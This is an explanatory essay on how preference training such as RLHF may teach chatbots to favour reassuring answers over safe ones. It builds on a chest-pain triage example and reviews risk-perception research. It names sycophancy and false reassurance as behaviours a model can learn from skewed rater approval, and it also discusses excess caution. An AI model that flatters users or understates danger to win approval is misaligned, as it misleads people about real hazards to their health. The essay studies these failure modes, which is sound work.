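# When human feedback rewards feeling safe over being safe

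## Perceived safety, actual hazard and training on human preferences

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human approval. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. When a question concerns a danger, such as a symptom, a cleaning product or a mountain route, an answer can win approval by reducing the risk of harm or by making the reader feel safe, and often it does both. Psychologists have long known that people's sense of danger differs from measured danger in fairly regular ways. How this affects AI systems that learn from people's preferences is a newer question, and there is less direct evidence on it.

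### One message, two answers

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 54-year-old man tells a chatbot at ten in the evening that his chest has felt tight for half an hour. Work has been bad all week, and he wants to know whether it is just stress.

The model produces two answers. The soothing one says that a week like his would leave anyone tense and that stress often causes a tight chest. It advises him to try slow breathing, go to bed, and see a doctor if the feeling is still there in a few days. The urgent one says that tightness lasting this long can be a heart attack, that nobody can rule one out over a chat, and that he should call an ambulance now, even though the cause may well be harmless.

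A rater is a person who judges a model's answers to help train or test it. The rater sees the two answers side by side, clicks on the one they think is better, and moves on to the next pair without ever learning what happened to the man.

Medical advice supports the urgent answer. The NHS's *Chest pain* page advises calling 999 for sudden chest discomfort that does not go away, and notes that it can feel like squeezing or pressure. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2021) lists tightness as a form of chest pain and tells clinicians that patients with acute symptoms should call 911 immediately.

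The soothing answer still has some basis. The British Heart Foundation lists anxiety, heartburn and muscle pain among the common causes of chest pain unrelated to the heart. The *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 5.1% of patients who come to American emergency departments with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one), and more than half have a cause outside the heart. Those figures describe people who went to hospital, and the rates may be higher or lower among people who type their symptoms into a chatbot. Gulati and colleagues also warn that the intensity of symptoms often doesn't match the seriousness of the disease, so the man's own impression of how bad his symptoms are is weak evidence of how much danger he is in.

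Even if the rater learned the outcome the next morning, that one outcome probably wouldn't reveal the fault in the soothing answer, which shows up only across many similar cases. The man would most likely be fine, so the answer would look both correct and kinder.

### Hazard, expected harm and perceived risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several senses of "risk", including the cause of an unwanted event, the probability of the event, and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. "Hazard" is used more consistently. OPSS, the British product safety office, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm", which includes substances, buildings and activities as well as products. The US National Academies use "hazard" for something with the potential to do harm, and "risk" when they also consider how probable each level of harm is.

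Suppose 1,000 people send the man's message and 50 of them are having a heart attack, a rate of one in 20, which is close to the hospital figure. Suppose also that one in ten of those 50 would die at home but would live if they reached a hospital in time. This second number is made up for illustration. The hazard is the untreated heart attack. Its probability is 50 in 1,000, and its severity, for someone who stays at home, is a one in ten chance of a death that treatment would have prevented. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm from staying at home of five deaths for every 1,000 people.

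*Actual hazard* means this expected harm, as best anyone can measure it, and it applies to advice as well as to activities. If all 1,000 people follow the soothing answer, five are expected to die. The urgent answer would prevent most or all of those deaths if everyone followed it, but it would also send 950 people to hospital who aren't having a heart attack.

A rarer, deadlier condition could carry the same expected harm. If only five of the 1,000 had it, and all five would die at home but survive in hospital, staying at home would again mean five expected deaths. Few people would feel that the two situations were equal.

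*Perceived risk* is how dangerous something seems to a person, whatever its measured harm. One of the thousand has never known anybody with heart trouble and hardly worries, while another watched a colleague collapse at work last week and is certain of dying. Because their messages are the same, their expected harm judged from those messages is also the same. *Risk and hazard*, a public health text from HealthKnowledge, notes that when people rank hazards by how dangerous they seem, the ranking often differs from one based on objective probabilities. Perceived risk depends partly on whether people think they can control a hazard, and survey researchers have found that dread and newness also affect it. OPSS keeps such considerations out of the risk assessment itself. Officials consider public perception, familiarity and controllability afterwards, when they decide what to do about the result.

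*Felt safety* is how safe a person feels after reading an answer. The soothing answer may well raise the felt safety of all 1,000 people, but the number of heart attacks among them is still 50.

### From a choice to a trained model

Preference training teaches a model to produce answers that raters, or systems that imitate raters, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text, and then from example questions and answers, so that it can hold a conversation.

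Developers begin by sampling two answers to the same message from a language model. The model builds each answer piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to a set of probabilities, so one answer can be soothing and the other urgent.

Companies then ask raters to choose between responses. Some raters are ordinary users, whom ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks which is better. Others are paid. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes the paid raters as typically crowdsourced workers, whom companies may screen for education, good writing or agreement with other raters. A person can pass this screening without knowing any cardiology. The instructions commonly ask for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, but raters must work out for themselves what those words require in a reply to someone with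 a tight chest.

The rater may be able to mark how much better one answer is than the other, but Lambert notes that developers usually keep only which answer won. He adds that the winner is often not correct in any absolute sense, since it only has to beat the alternative. A third answer might have given the man the same urgent instruction more gently and told him to sit down while he waited for the ambulance, but a rater cannot choose an answer that the model did not produce.

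Next, the developers fit a reward model, usually an adapted copy of the language model, which outputs a single number for any answer. They adjust it over a large collection of choices until the winning answers tend to get higher numbers than the losing ones. It can then score answers that no person has looked at. Its training data contain the messages, the answers and the winners, but not the condition of the man's heart or what happened to him the next morning.

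Finally, the developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model answers a batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This repeats many times, usually with a constraint that keeps the model from changing too much from its starting point. A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization, leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, which are the source of the training signal in both methods.

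Much of what this process adds is manner, and Lambert credits RLHF with the warm, engaging style that people now expect of chatbots. Lambert's example is a user panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practice and stop overthinking, while a warmer one first agrees that this sounds stressful, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. The warm reply is probably better in every respect for a presentation, but the soothing answer to the man with the tight chest has much the same tone and advice.

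### AI judges and written rubrics

For many purposes, people now do little of this rating. Lambert estimates that one comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes more than ten, when a human makes it, and less than a cent when a capable AI model does. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater and picks the better of two answers. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, developed an early version called Constitutional AI, in which the model judges answers against a written list of principles, such as truthfulness.

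A rubric is a list of criteria, often specific to one question, with points for meeting each. A rubric for replies to the man's message might give five points for telling him to call an ambulance and one for a calm tone, and deduct two for a confident diagnosis. Lambert reprints instructions for generating science rubrics. Under these instructions, "essential" criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, and an answer that misses any of them fails. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of supervision in fields where no automatic check can determine whether an answer is right.

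Rubrics seem to partly correct the preference for soothing answers, because someone has to write down in advance that advice to call an ambulance matters more than tone. But Yang and colleagues point out that a rubric can miss what its author did not foresee, and that a rater's general impression of an answer can affect the scores for separate criteria. Another weakness is that a language model often writes the rubric.

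AI judges have not removed people from the process either. According to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human choices are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI choices are consistent but can be systematically biased. An AI judge that slightly favored reassuring answers would probably favor them in pair after pair. Like the human rater, it would decide without knowing what happened to the man.

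### When approval tracks safety

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) present the safety case for RLHF, which is that training shifts a model toward safer answers if raters consistently reward harmless behavior. They say this assumes that raters can recognize a good answer and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully.

For many dangers, the assumption about raters is plausible. Most adults know, or will believe, that mixing bleach with ammonia produces a poisonous gas, so a rater who prefers the answer with the warning prefers the safer answer. The assumption is harder to grant for the man with the tight chest. A rater might know the medical advice and follow it, might imagine being the man at ten at night and prefer the answer that would let him sleep, or might choose the ambulance because heart attacks are frightening. In the last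 case, the rater approves the safe answer out of fear, and the same fear would lead them to choose the ambulance for a pulled muscle.

Whether approval reflects safety or the feeling of safety depends a good deal on who does the rating. Lambert mentions that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked whether the person who rates an answer should be the person who asked the question. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Frightened users who rate the answers to their own questions have a reason to prefer soothing ones.

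For harm to occur, the rater's perceived risk must also differ from the actual hazard, the reward model must learn that difference, and the trained model must give different advice as a result. Evidence for one of these steps does not establish the next. Surveys about nuclear power or air travel are evidence of how people see those hazards, but concluding that paid raters bring the same feelings to comparing chatbot answers requires a further inference.

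### False reassurance and excess caution

*False reassurance* is an answer that lowers a user's worry without good reason. The soothing answer is false reassurance for all 1,000 people who sent the message, including the 950 who were not having a heart attack, because nothing in the message gave good reason to rule one out.

*Excess caution* is a warning or refusal out of proportion to the actual hazard. Whether "call an ambulance" is excess caution depends on what the user wrote. Gulati and colleagues consider pain that lasts only a few seconds, or that a patient can locate within a very small area, unlikely to come from poor blood supply to the heart. If a healthy 25-year-old woman reports a two-second stab under one rib when she twists in her chair, sending an ambulance is excess caution. Doctors also try to avoid this error, and the American Heart Association advises that patients whose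 chest pain clinicians have judged low-risk do not need urgent tests for coronary disease. Flatly refusing to discuss symptoms would also be excessive for the woman with rib pain, and it could be dangerous for the man with the tight chest because it would leave out the one instruction he needed.

The two errors rarely do equal harm. False reassurance can lead to undertriage, which sends a patient to less urgent care than the condition needs, and excess caution can lead to the opposite, overtriage. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) write in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that undertriage may delay or rule out treatment that would have saved a life, while overtriage mainly adds to the use of health services. Suppose that falsely reassuring someone who is having a heart attack carries a one-in-ten chance of a preventable death. If one in every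 20 messages came from such a person, sending 1,000 senders to hospital would prevent five deaths and cause 950 unnecessary trips, which most people would accept. If only one in every 100,000 did, preventing one death would mean sending a million people to hospital. A rater needs some idea of how often such symptoms turn out to be deadly to tell which of these situations a message belongs to.

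## How people estimate the frequency of deadly hazards

Most of what psychologists know about how well people judge the frequency of deadly hazards comes from asking people how many deaths each hazard causes a year. Researchers can measure the errors by comparing these estimates with death registers. Frequency is one part of perceived risk, alongside dread and control.

### Forty-one causes of death

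In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues listed 41 causes of death, ranging from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone in the United States, to broad categories such as heart disease and "all disease". They arranged the causes in 106 pairs and gave them to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon. The League is a civic organization, and the researchers considered its members among the best-informed people in town. For each pair, participants chose the cause more likely to kill a randomly picked American in the next year, then wrote down how many times more likely it was.

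Students chose correctly in 71% of pairs and League members in 77%. Both groups usually got the order right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but some of their errors were large. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of students and 23% of League members chose stroke. Most students also thought that botulism, a rare form of food poisoning that killed about two Americans a year, was deadlier than lightning, which killed about 107. The ratios people wrote down were less accurate than their choices. A typical student's ratios were wrong by a factor of 22.5, and a typical League member's by 17.6.

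To test whether people are just bad at judging large ratios, Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated the task with pairs of English words and pairs of occupations. People did better on both. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between judged and true ratios was 0.90 for words and 0.81 for occupations, compared with 0.69 for students judging causes of death. One likely reason is that people see thousands of words a day but encounter few deaths.

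Another 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause directly. As a starting point, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. These are some of the geometric mean estimates from the group given the motor vehicle figure. A geometric mean keeps a few enormous answers from dominating the average.

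| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The starting figure affected the students' estimates. Those who started from 1,000 electrocutions gave lower average estimates than the other group for 34 of the 41 causes. Their average for homicide was 3,691, less than half the other group's.

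### Compression and errors about particular causes

The largest actual figure in the table is 369,000 times the smallest, while the largest estimate is about 370 times the smallest. People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, which compressed the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues call this the primary bias. In the group given the motor vehicle figure, the switch from overestimating to underestimating came at around 800 deaths a year.

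Compression can't explain why the estimate for tornado deaths was five times the estimate for lightning deaths, when lightning killed slightly more people. To isolate such errors, the researchers fitted a curve that gave the typical estimate for a cause of death at each frequency, then measured how far the estimate for each cause was from the curve. Estimates for accidents, pregnancy, floods, tornadoes and cancer were well above it, while those for diabetes, lightning, heart disease, tuberculosis and asthma were well below. The researchers called these deviations the secondary bias. The deviations were highly consistent between the two groups of students, with a correlation of 0.91.

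"Overestimated" here means that the students' estimate was higher than the curve gives for a cause that common, even if it was below the true toll. They put homicide at less than half its true toll, but that was still about twice the curve's value. Cancer was also overestimated in this sense. The students' figure was a seventh of the true one, but they underestimated most other causes of that size even more.

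### Availability and the news

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads people when examples are memorable for some other reason.

Lichtenstein and colleagues used availability to explain both kinds of error. If people can recall about as many deaths from a rare cause as from a common one, their estimates for the two will be too close together, which produces compression. To explain errors about particular causes, they suggested that readers remember the dramatic deaths that newspapers cover heavily, which raises their estimates for those causes. They also pointed out that students are young and seldom see anyone die of stroke or diabetes,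 which could bias their estimates even without newspaper coverage.

To measure coverage, the researchers went through 184 days of the local newspaper. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and 12 from stroke, although stroke killed more than 2,000 times as many Americans. Homicides appeared 9.6 times as often as suicides, even though suicides were more common in reality. Of all the single measures the researchers tried, the number of deaths reported in the newspaper best predicted how far the direct estimates fell from the curve. This correlation across causes of death can't establish that reading the newspaper produced the errors.

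A warning might help people compensate if their errors came from memorable news stories. The researchers told 30 students about the effects of publicity and vivid memories and asked them to resist these effects when judging 31 pairs of hazards. The students did no better than a group that got no warning. In a second attempt, students saw earlier participants' wrong answers and tried to improve them. Those who also read an explanation of the likely causes of the errors improved 54% of the answers, compared with 52% for those who didn't read it.

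News coverage is still far from proportional to deaths. *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, by the research website Our World in Data, compared American deaths with coverage in three news outlets. Heart disease accounted for 29% of the deaths and 2.8% of the *New York Times* coverage, while cancer accounted for 27% and 4.1%. The comparison used news data from Media Cloud, whose article of the same name (2025) reports that violent deaths dominate the coverage.

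### Pachur's reanalysis

Textbooks and popular books turned the 1978 results into a general rule that people overestimate dramatic causes of death because the news exaggerates them. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that nobody had tested statistically whether the students misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes differently, and that nearly everyone who repeated the rule relied on the same data.

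Pachur screened 816 articles for studies that had used at least half of the 41 causes and had measured both people's estimates and media coverage. Only two studies qualified besides the original, and Pachur had worked on both. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005), collected estimates from 45 students in Germany and counted how often each cause of death appeared in a large archive of German newspapers. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, in *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012), collected estimates from 85 students in Switzerland, who also reported how many deaths from each cause they could recall from the media.

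Individual examples from the German study support either side. Homicide killed 800 Germans a year and asthma 4,086, but the median estimates were 1,000 for homicide and 250 for asthma, as the rule would predict. Drowning and tuberculosis killed almost the same number, 538 and 551. Drowning is surely the more dramatic death, yet the median estimate for it was 51, compared with 100 for tuberculosis.

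To test the rule across all the causes, Pachur compared rankings. A cause's relative rank is the share of the other causes that rank below it, or (*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1), where *r* is its position counting up from the rarest and *N* is the number of causes. In the 1978 list, tornadoes ranked 10th in actual deaths, a relative rank of 9/40, or 0.225. They ranked 14th in the estimates of the group given the motor vehicle figure, a relative rank of 0.325. The difference, +0.1, is how far people moved tornadoes up the list. Diabetes moved down, from 0.8 to 0.625. Pachur calculated the same kind of difference between media coverage and actual deaths.

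He then classified 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, using remarks by the original researchers. This coding probably favors the original conclusion, because the researchers sometimes called a cause sensational to explain why people had overestimated it. As an independent measure, Pachur had 250 people rate how dramatic each cause was on a nine-point scale.

The statistical test checks whether how dramatic a cause is helps predict how far it moved up or down, after accounting for its actual rank. The result is a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit models with and without drama. A value of 1 favors neither model. By convention, values above 3 are at least moderate evidence for an effect, and values below one third are at least moderate evidence against one. Ordinary significance tests can't provide evidence that there is no effect, since a non-significant result may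 only mean that the data are too sparse.

For media coverage, drama mattered in all three data sets, and the combined Bayes factor was about 2,400. For people's estimates, the results were different:

| Data set | Bayes factor, dramatic or undramatic | Bayes factor, drama ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and colleagues | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Hertwig and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Pachur and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.07 |
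| All three combined | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The original data show the effect, but the German and Swiss data count against it. Rankings can miss large underestimates, however. If people put heart disease near the top of the list but estimate its death toll at a small fraction of the true number, its rank hardly changes. Pachur acknowledges this, but replies that rankings were sensitive enough to detect the effect in the 1978 data.

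### Deaths in one's own circle

Pachur found that the deaths people knew of among family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates in all three data sets, with a combined Bayes factor of about 120. Media coverage predicted them only in the original data. These findings are correlational, but a later experiment with 143 people tested causation directly. Participants who had to recall more deaths in their own social network gave higher estimates of mortality, regardless of how much the media covered the risk.

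This version of availability is close to what Tversky and Kahneman had in mind, since one of their examples was judging the risk of a heart attack by recalling cases among one's acquaintances. Pachur's results count against the idea that people base their estimates on any vivid example, whatever its source. People may partly discount what they remember from the news because they know the news is selective.

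Relying on acquaintances is often sensible. Hertwig and colleagues found that the number of deaths people could recall in their circle had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the actual death toll across the assorted causes. For the number of people who get each type of cancer, the correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.44 for newspaper mentions. But a circle of acquaintances is a small sample. In one of the German studies, which used pairs of cancers and pairs of infectious diseases, participants could choose an answer from recalled cases in only 24% of the comparisons, because many knew nobody who had had either disease. Raters may rely on their acquaintances in the same way, although none of these studies tested raters.

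### Why compression may be partly a statistical effect

Regression to the mean would produce some of the compression in people's estimates even if their errors were random rather than biased. Suppose that, on logarithmic scales, actual deaths and estimates have the same average and the same spread, but the correlation between them, ρ, is less than 1. Causes whose actual deaths are *x* standard deviations from the average will then have estimates that average ρ*x* standard deviations from it. If ρ is 0.8, causes two standard deviations above the average in actual deaths have estimates that average only 1.6 above it, and estimates for rare causes are closer to the middle in the same way.

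Researchers can test this by grouping the same data by estimate instead. By the same formula, causes that people place two standard deviations above the average will actually be 1.6 above it. People now seem to overestimate common causes and underestimate rare ones, the opposite of compression. Hertwig and colleagues found this reversal when they plotted their German data both ways. The two curves weren't fully symmetrical, so random error probably isn't the whole explanation. Hertwig's team suggests that people may also avoid very large numbers. The 1978 study had rejected that idea because people showed no such reluctance when they compared words.

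Estimates also can't go below zero deaths, so for a cause that kills one or two people a year, they can be too low by only one or two deaths but too high by many more.

Someone who believes that heart disease kills 25,900 Americans a year is still badly wrong, whether the cause is bias or noise. But the reversal undermines the inference that a compressed curve shows a faulty way of thinking about rare and common dangers.

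### One question in four formats

Another experiment raises doubts about the numbers themselves. Researchers asked 158 people to estimate the lethality of 20 conditions, meaning the share of people with each condition in a given year who die of it. Each person answered in one of four formats, and the researchers converted every answer into deaths per 100,000 people with the condition.

| What people estimated | Influenza | Heart attack |
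|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 people with the condition | 393 | 13,011 |
| Total deaths, given the number with the condition | 6 | 3,666 |
| Survivors for each death | 26 | 131 |
| Total survivors, given the number of deaths | 511 | 27,477 |
| Figure from health statistics | 6 | 16,250 |

The four questions are mathematically equivalent, but for several conditions the answers differed more than a hundredfold, and for heart attacks the highest was about 210 times the lowest. Depending on which format it used, the study could have concluded that people exaggerate the lethality of heart attacks or that they hardly recognize it. The researchers considered several explanations, such as difficulty with large numbers and the effect of thinking about deaths instead of survivors, but none explained the answers of all four groups.

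The order of the conditions was much more stable. Rank correlations between the formats ranged from 0.72 to 0.83, and each format's ranking agreed well with the health statistics. A second experiment with ten of the conditions produced the same pattern. People seem to know roughly which conditions are deadlier but have no settled number in mind, so the format of the question affects the number they give.

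### Which findings hold up

Studies have repeatedly found this compression. In *Dead Reckoning*, Hakes and Viscusi (2004) asked 462 American adults to estimate the annual deaths from 23 causes. They too overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. The average estimate was 623 for botulism, which killed two people, and about 42,000 for heart disease, which killed 720,000. The switch from overestimating to underestimating came at about 1,500 deaths a year, compared with 800 or fewer in the 1978 study, so it doesn't happen at a fixed number of deaths. Education, which companies may use to screen raters, helped only somewhat. College graduates estimated about 83,000 deaths from heart disease, while everyone else estimated about 28,000.

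Some errors about particular causes of death also recur. In the 1978 study, in Germany and in Hakes and Viscusi's sample, people estimated diabetes deaths at about a tenth of the true number or less. But the claim that drama explains such errors has much weaker support than is commonly believed. Homicide is a dramatic cause of death, yet the adults in Hakes and Viscusi's sample estimated 23,000 homicides a year, close to the true number of 24,614.

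Pachur also analyzed eight American data sets that included people's estimates but no measure of media coverage. None gave even moderate evidence that drama affected the estimates. Across all 11 data sets, the Bayes factors were 0.40 and 0.67, which is weak evidence against an effect, and drama ratings still had a small positive association with people's errors. People might therefore slightly overestimate dramatic deaths. The evidence does not support the textbook claim that news coverage generally biases people's estimates, even though the coverage itself is clearly distorted. That distortion could still affect AI models, which learn from text.

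Raters know the order of hazards more reliably than the actual rates, but the choice between a soothing and an urgent answer depends on the rates. Pachur's results are also about counts of deaths. He notes that the media may still affect how risky a hazard feels, and a person can know that a hazard kills few people and still fear it.

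## How dread, familiarity and control shape perceived risk

The psychometric paradigm is a survey method that explains perceived risk by how people rate hazards on qualities such as the potential for catastrophe. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that laypeople's ratings of risk differ even from their own estimates of annual deaths, because the ratings also depend on these qualities. Experts' ratings follow annual deaths much more closely.

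In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society had found, by trial and error, roughly the right balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so accident and economic data would show which risks people accept. He concluded that the public tolerates about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions, so they asked people directly.

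### Thirty activities and nine scales

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff's team recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters in Oregon and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies, from handguns and nuclear power to swimming and food coloring. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study as closely as they could. They ran it online in August 2013 with 83 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analyzed the answers of the 75 who had evidently read the instructions.

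One group of participants judged only risk. They considered everyone who might die because of an activity, so the risk of electricity included deaths among the miners who dig the coal. They put the 30 activities in order, gave the least risky a 10, and rated the others in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. A second group rated benefits in the same way and was told to ignore the risks. Both groups then said whether each activity's current risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the activity would have to be.

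Finally, everyone rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether skill or care can prevent harm, whether the risk is new or old, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it "on the level of a gut reaction", and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

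The order of the risk ratings hardly changed in 35 years, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two studies. In 2013, handguns had the highest average rating at 77, followed by nuclear power at 64. Food coloring, food preservatives and contraceptives tied for the lowest at 17.

### From nine scales to two factors

Averaging the answers gives a table with a row for each of the 30 hazards and a column for each of the nine scales. Many of the columns are correlated. For example, people tend to consider involuntary hazards uncontrollable, and in 2013 the correlation between involuntariness and controllability was −0.80. Factor analysis replaces such overlapping columns with a few new ones. Fox-Glassman and Weber used a version that finds the weighted sum of the nine scales that captures as much of the variation among hazards as possible, then another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that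 captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

Each scale has a loading on each factor, which is the correlation between the two. These are the loadings from 2013:

| A high score means the risk is | Unknown risk | Dread risk |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.34 | −0.88 |
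| Old and familiar | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Catastrophic | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The sum of the squared loadings in a column is the amount of variation that the factor accounts for, out of a total of nine, one for each scale. The sum is 4.23 for unknown risk (47% of the total) and 3.31 for dread risk (37%). Two numbers per hazard therefore preserve 84% of the variation in the nine scales, and a third factor would add only 6%.

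Researchers chose the names "unknown risk" and "dread risk" after looking at the loadings, and the factors behind those names have shifted. In 1978, unknown risk accounted for 59% of the variation and the other factor for 21%. The dread scale loaded about equally on both, at 0.67 and 0.60. Controllability loaded mainly on unknown risk in 1978 but mainly on dread risk by 2013, as it had in some of Slovic's later studies. Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that neither sample was large enough to compare the two sets of loadings statistically.

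Factor analysis also can't find a quality that the researchers didn't ask people to rate. When the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people directly how similar pairs of hazards were, people judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, though its scores on the rating scales were very different from theirs. Slovic and colleagues conclude from such results that people see hazards from several perspectives and that no single map represents all of those perspectives.

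### Dreaded hazards and unfamiliar ones

Dread is the better established influence. In the 1978 data, the dread scale correlated at 0.64 with perceived risk. Slovic and colleagues found that people considered hazards with higher scores on the dread factor riskier and wanted the government to regulate them more strictly. In 2013, each additional unit of dread risk was associated with 4.4 more points of perceived risk.

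Unfamiliarity went with lower perceived risk, by 4.5 points for each additional unit of unknown risk. This is because participants gave some of the lowest risk ratings to food coloring and vaccinations, even though they thought the people exposed knew little about the risks. They gave some of the highest ratings to handguns, smoking and firefighting, whose dangers are old and obvious.

Newness does raise perceived risk in another of Fox-Glassman and Weber's analyses, which used all nine scales at once. With the other eight held constant, a hazard one point newer was rated 14.4 points riskier. But a hazard one point more controllable was rated 14.7 points riskier, the opposite of what most accounts of risk perception predict. Thirty hazards are few for estimating the separate effects of nine overlapping scales. Few hazards on the list are both new and well understood by the people exposed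 to them, so there is little data for separating the effect of newness from that of ignorance. In 1978 the simple correlations of newness and controllability with perceived risk were both close to zero.

The claim that new hazards feel worse than old ones is therefore weaker than the claim about dread, at least for a mixed list like this one. Nuclear power, for example, was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk in 1978. By 2013 it had fallen to tenth of 30 on unknown risk, but people still dreaded it most of anything on the list and ranked it second for risk.

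### Nuclear power and motor vehicles

The 2013 ratings allow a direct comparison of nuclear power with a familiar hazard that kills far more people.

| Average rating in 2013 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (least risky item = 10) | 64 | 50 |
| Perceived benefit (least beneficial item = 10) | 58 | 60 |
| Dread (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| Controllability (1 to 7) | 2.19 | 4.41 |
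| Catastrophic potential (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 4.10 |
| Times safer it would have to be | 2.5 | 7.9 |

Participants judged nuclear power 28% riskier than motor vehicles. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024. Nobody has confirmed any deaths among the American public from radiation released by a commercial reactor. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes 0.03 deaths worldwide per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Even at that rate, the roughly 780 terawatt-hours American reactors produce each year would mean about 23 deaths.

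The last row of the table shows that the people who had judged risk wanted motor vehicles to become almost eight times safer, but nuclear power only two and a half times safer. They evidently knew that cars were killing too many people, yet they still rated nuclear power as riskier. Their ratings of "risk" must therefore have included something besides the current death toll.

The thought of a disaster was probably part of why people saw nuclear power as so risky. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe asking people how many deaths each activity would cause in an average year and how many times more in a disastrous one. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The official Reactor Safety Study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident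 would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers, and that the odds against it in any year were about 2,000,000 to 1.

The actual hazard also includes possible catastrophes, because expected harm counts rare events. But at the engineers' odds, even an accident that killed 100,000 people would add an average of one death every 20 years. Expected deaths alone would justify the ratings only if respondents also thought the accident was thousands of times more probable than the engineers did. Some may have thought so, and with reason, because reviewers later concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Survey respondents estimated how bad a disastrous year would be, but not how likely one was.

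### Averages and individuals

These results describe averages, and individuals differ a good deal. Kendall's *W* measures how much a group's rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. For perceived risk, it was 0.50 in 1978 and 0.37 in 2013. The average correlation between two people's rankings is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of people. For the 33 people who judged risk in 2013, this is about 0.35, so one participant's ranking was only a rough guide to another's. Participants agreed even less on how much people dread each hazard, and least on how controllable each one is.

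Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, tested whether the two factors describe individuals. They had 382 people, recruited online, rate the risks and benefits of 24 activities, and added newer concerns such as global warming and fake news on the internet. Unknown risk and dread risk appeared again in the averaged ratings, which is good evidence that the structure doesn't depend on the 1978 list. They found only modest support for it in individuals' ratings.

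Slovic and colleagues describe an earlier study by Tiemann and Tiemann that sorted people by how they combine risk and benefit. Some attended mainly to benefits and others mainly to risks. A third group saw some activities as both risky and valuable, while "polarized" people thought that whatever was beneficial was also safe. A company that collects preferences from a few hundred raters can expect their average dread of nuclear power to resemble the surveys, but the surveys are much less useful for predicting the dread of the particular rater who reads an answer about it.

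### Control and optimism

Controllability is the degree to which people think skill or care can protect them from a hazard. The 2013 participants rated drinking alcohol, swimming and using power mowers among the most controllable risks, and nuclear power, commercial aviation and surgery as the least controllable. They also dreaded controllable hazards less, with a correlation of −0.70 between controllability and dread. But when they rated how risky an activity was, they considered everyone it might kill. A feeling of control has a clearer effect when people judge the danger to themselves.

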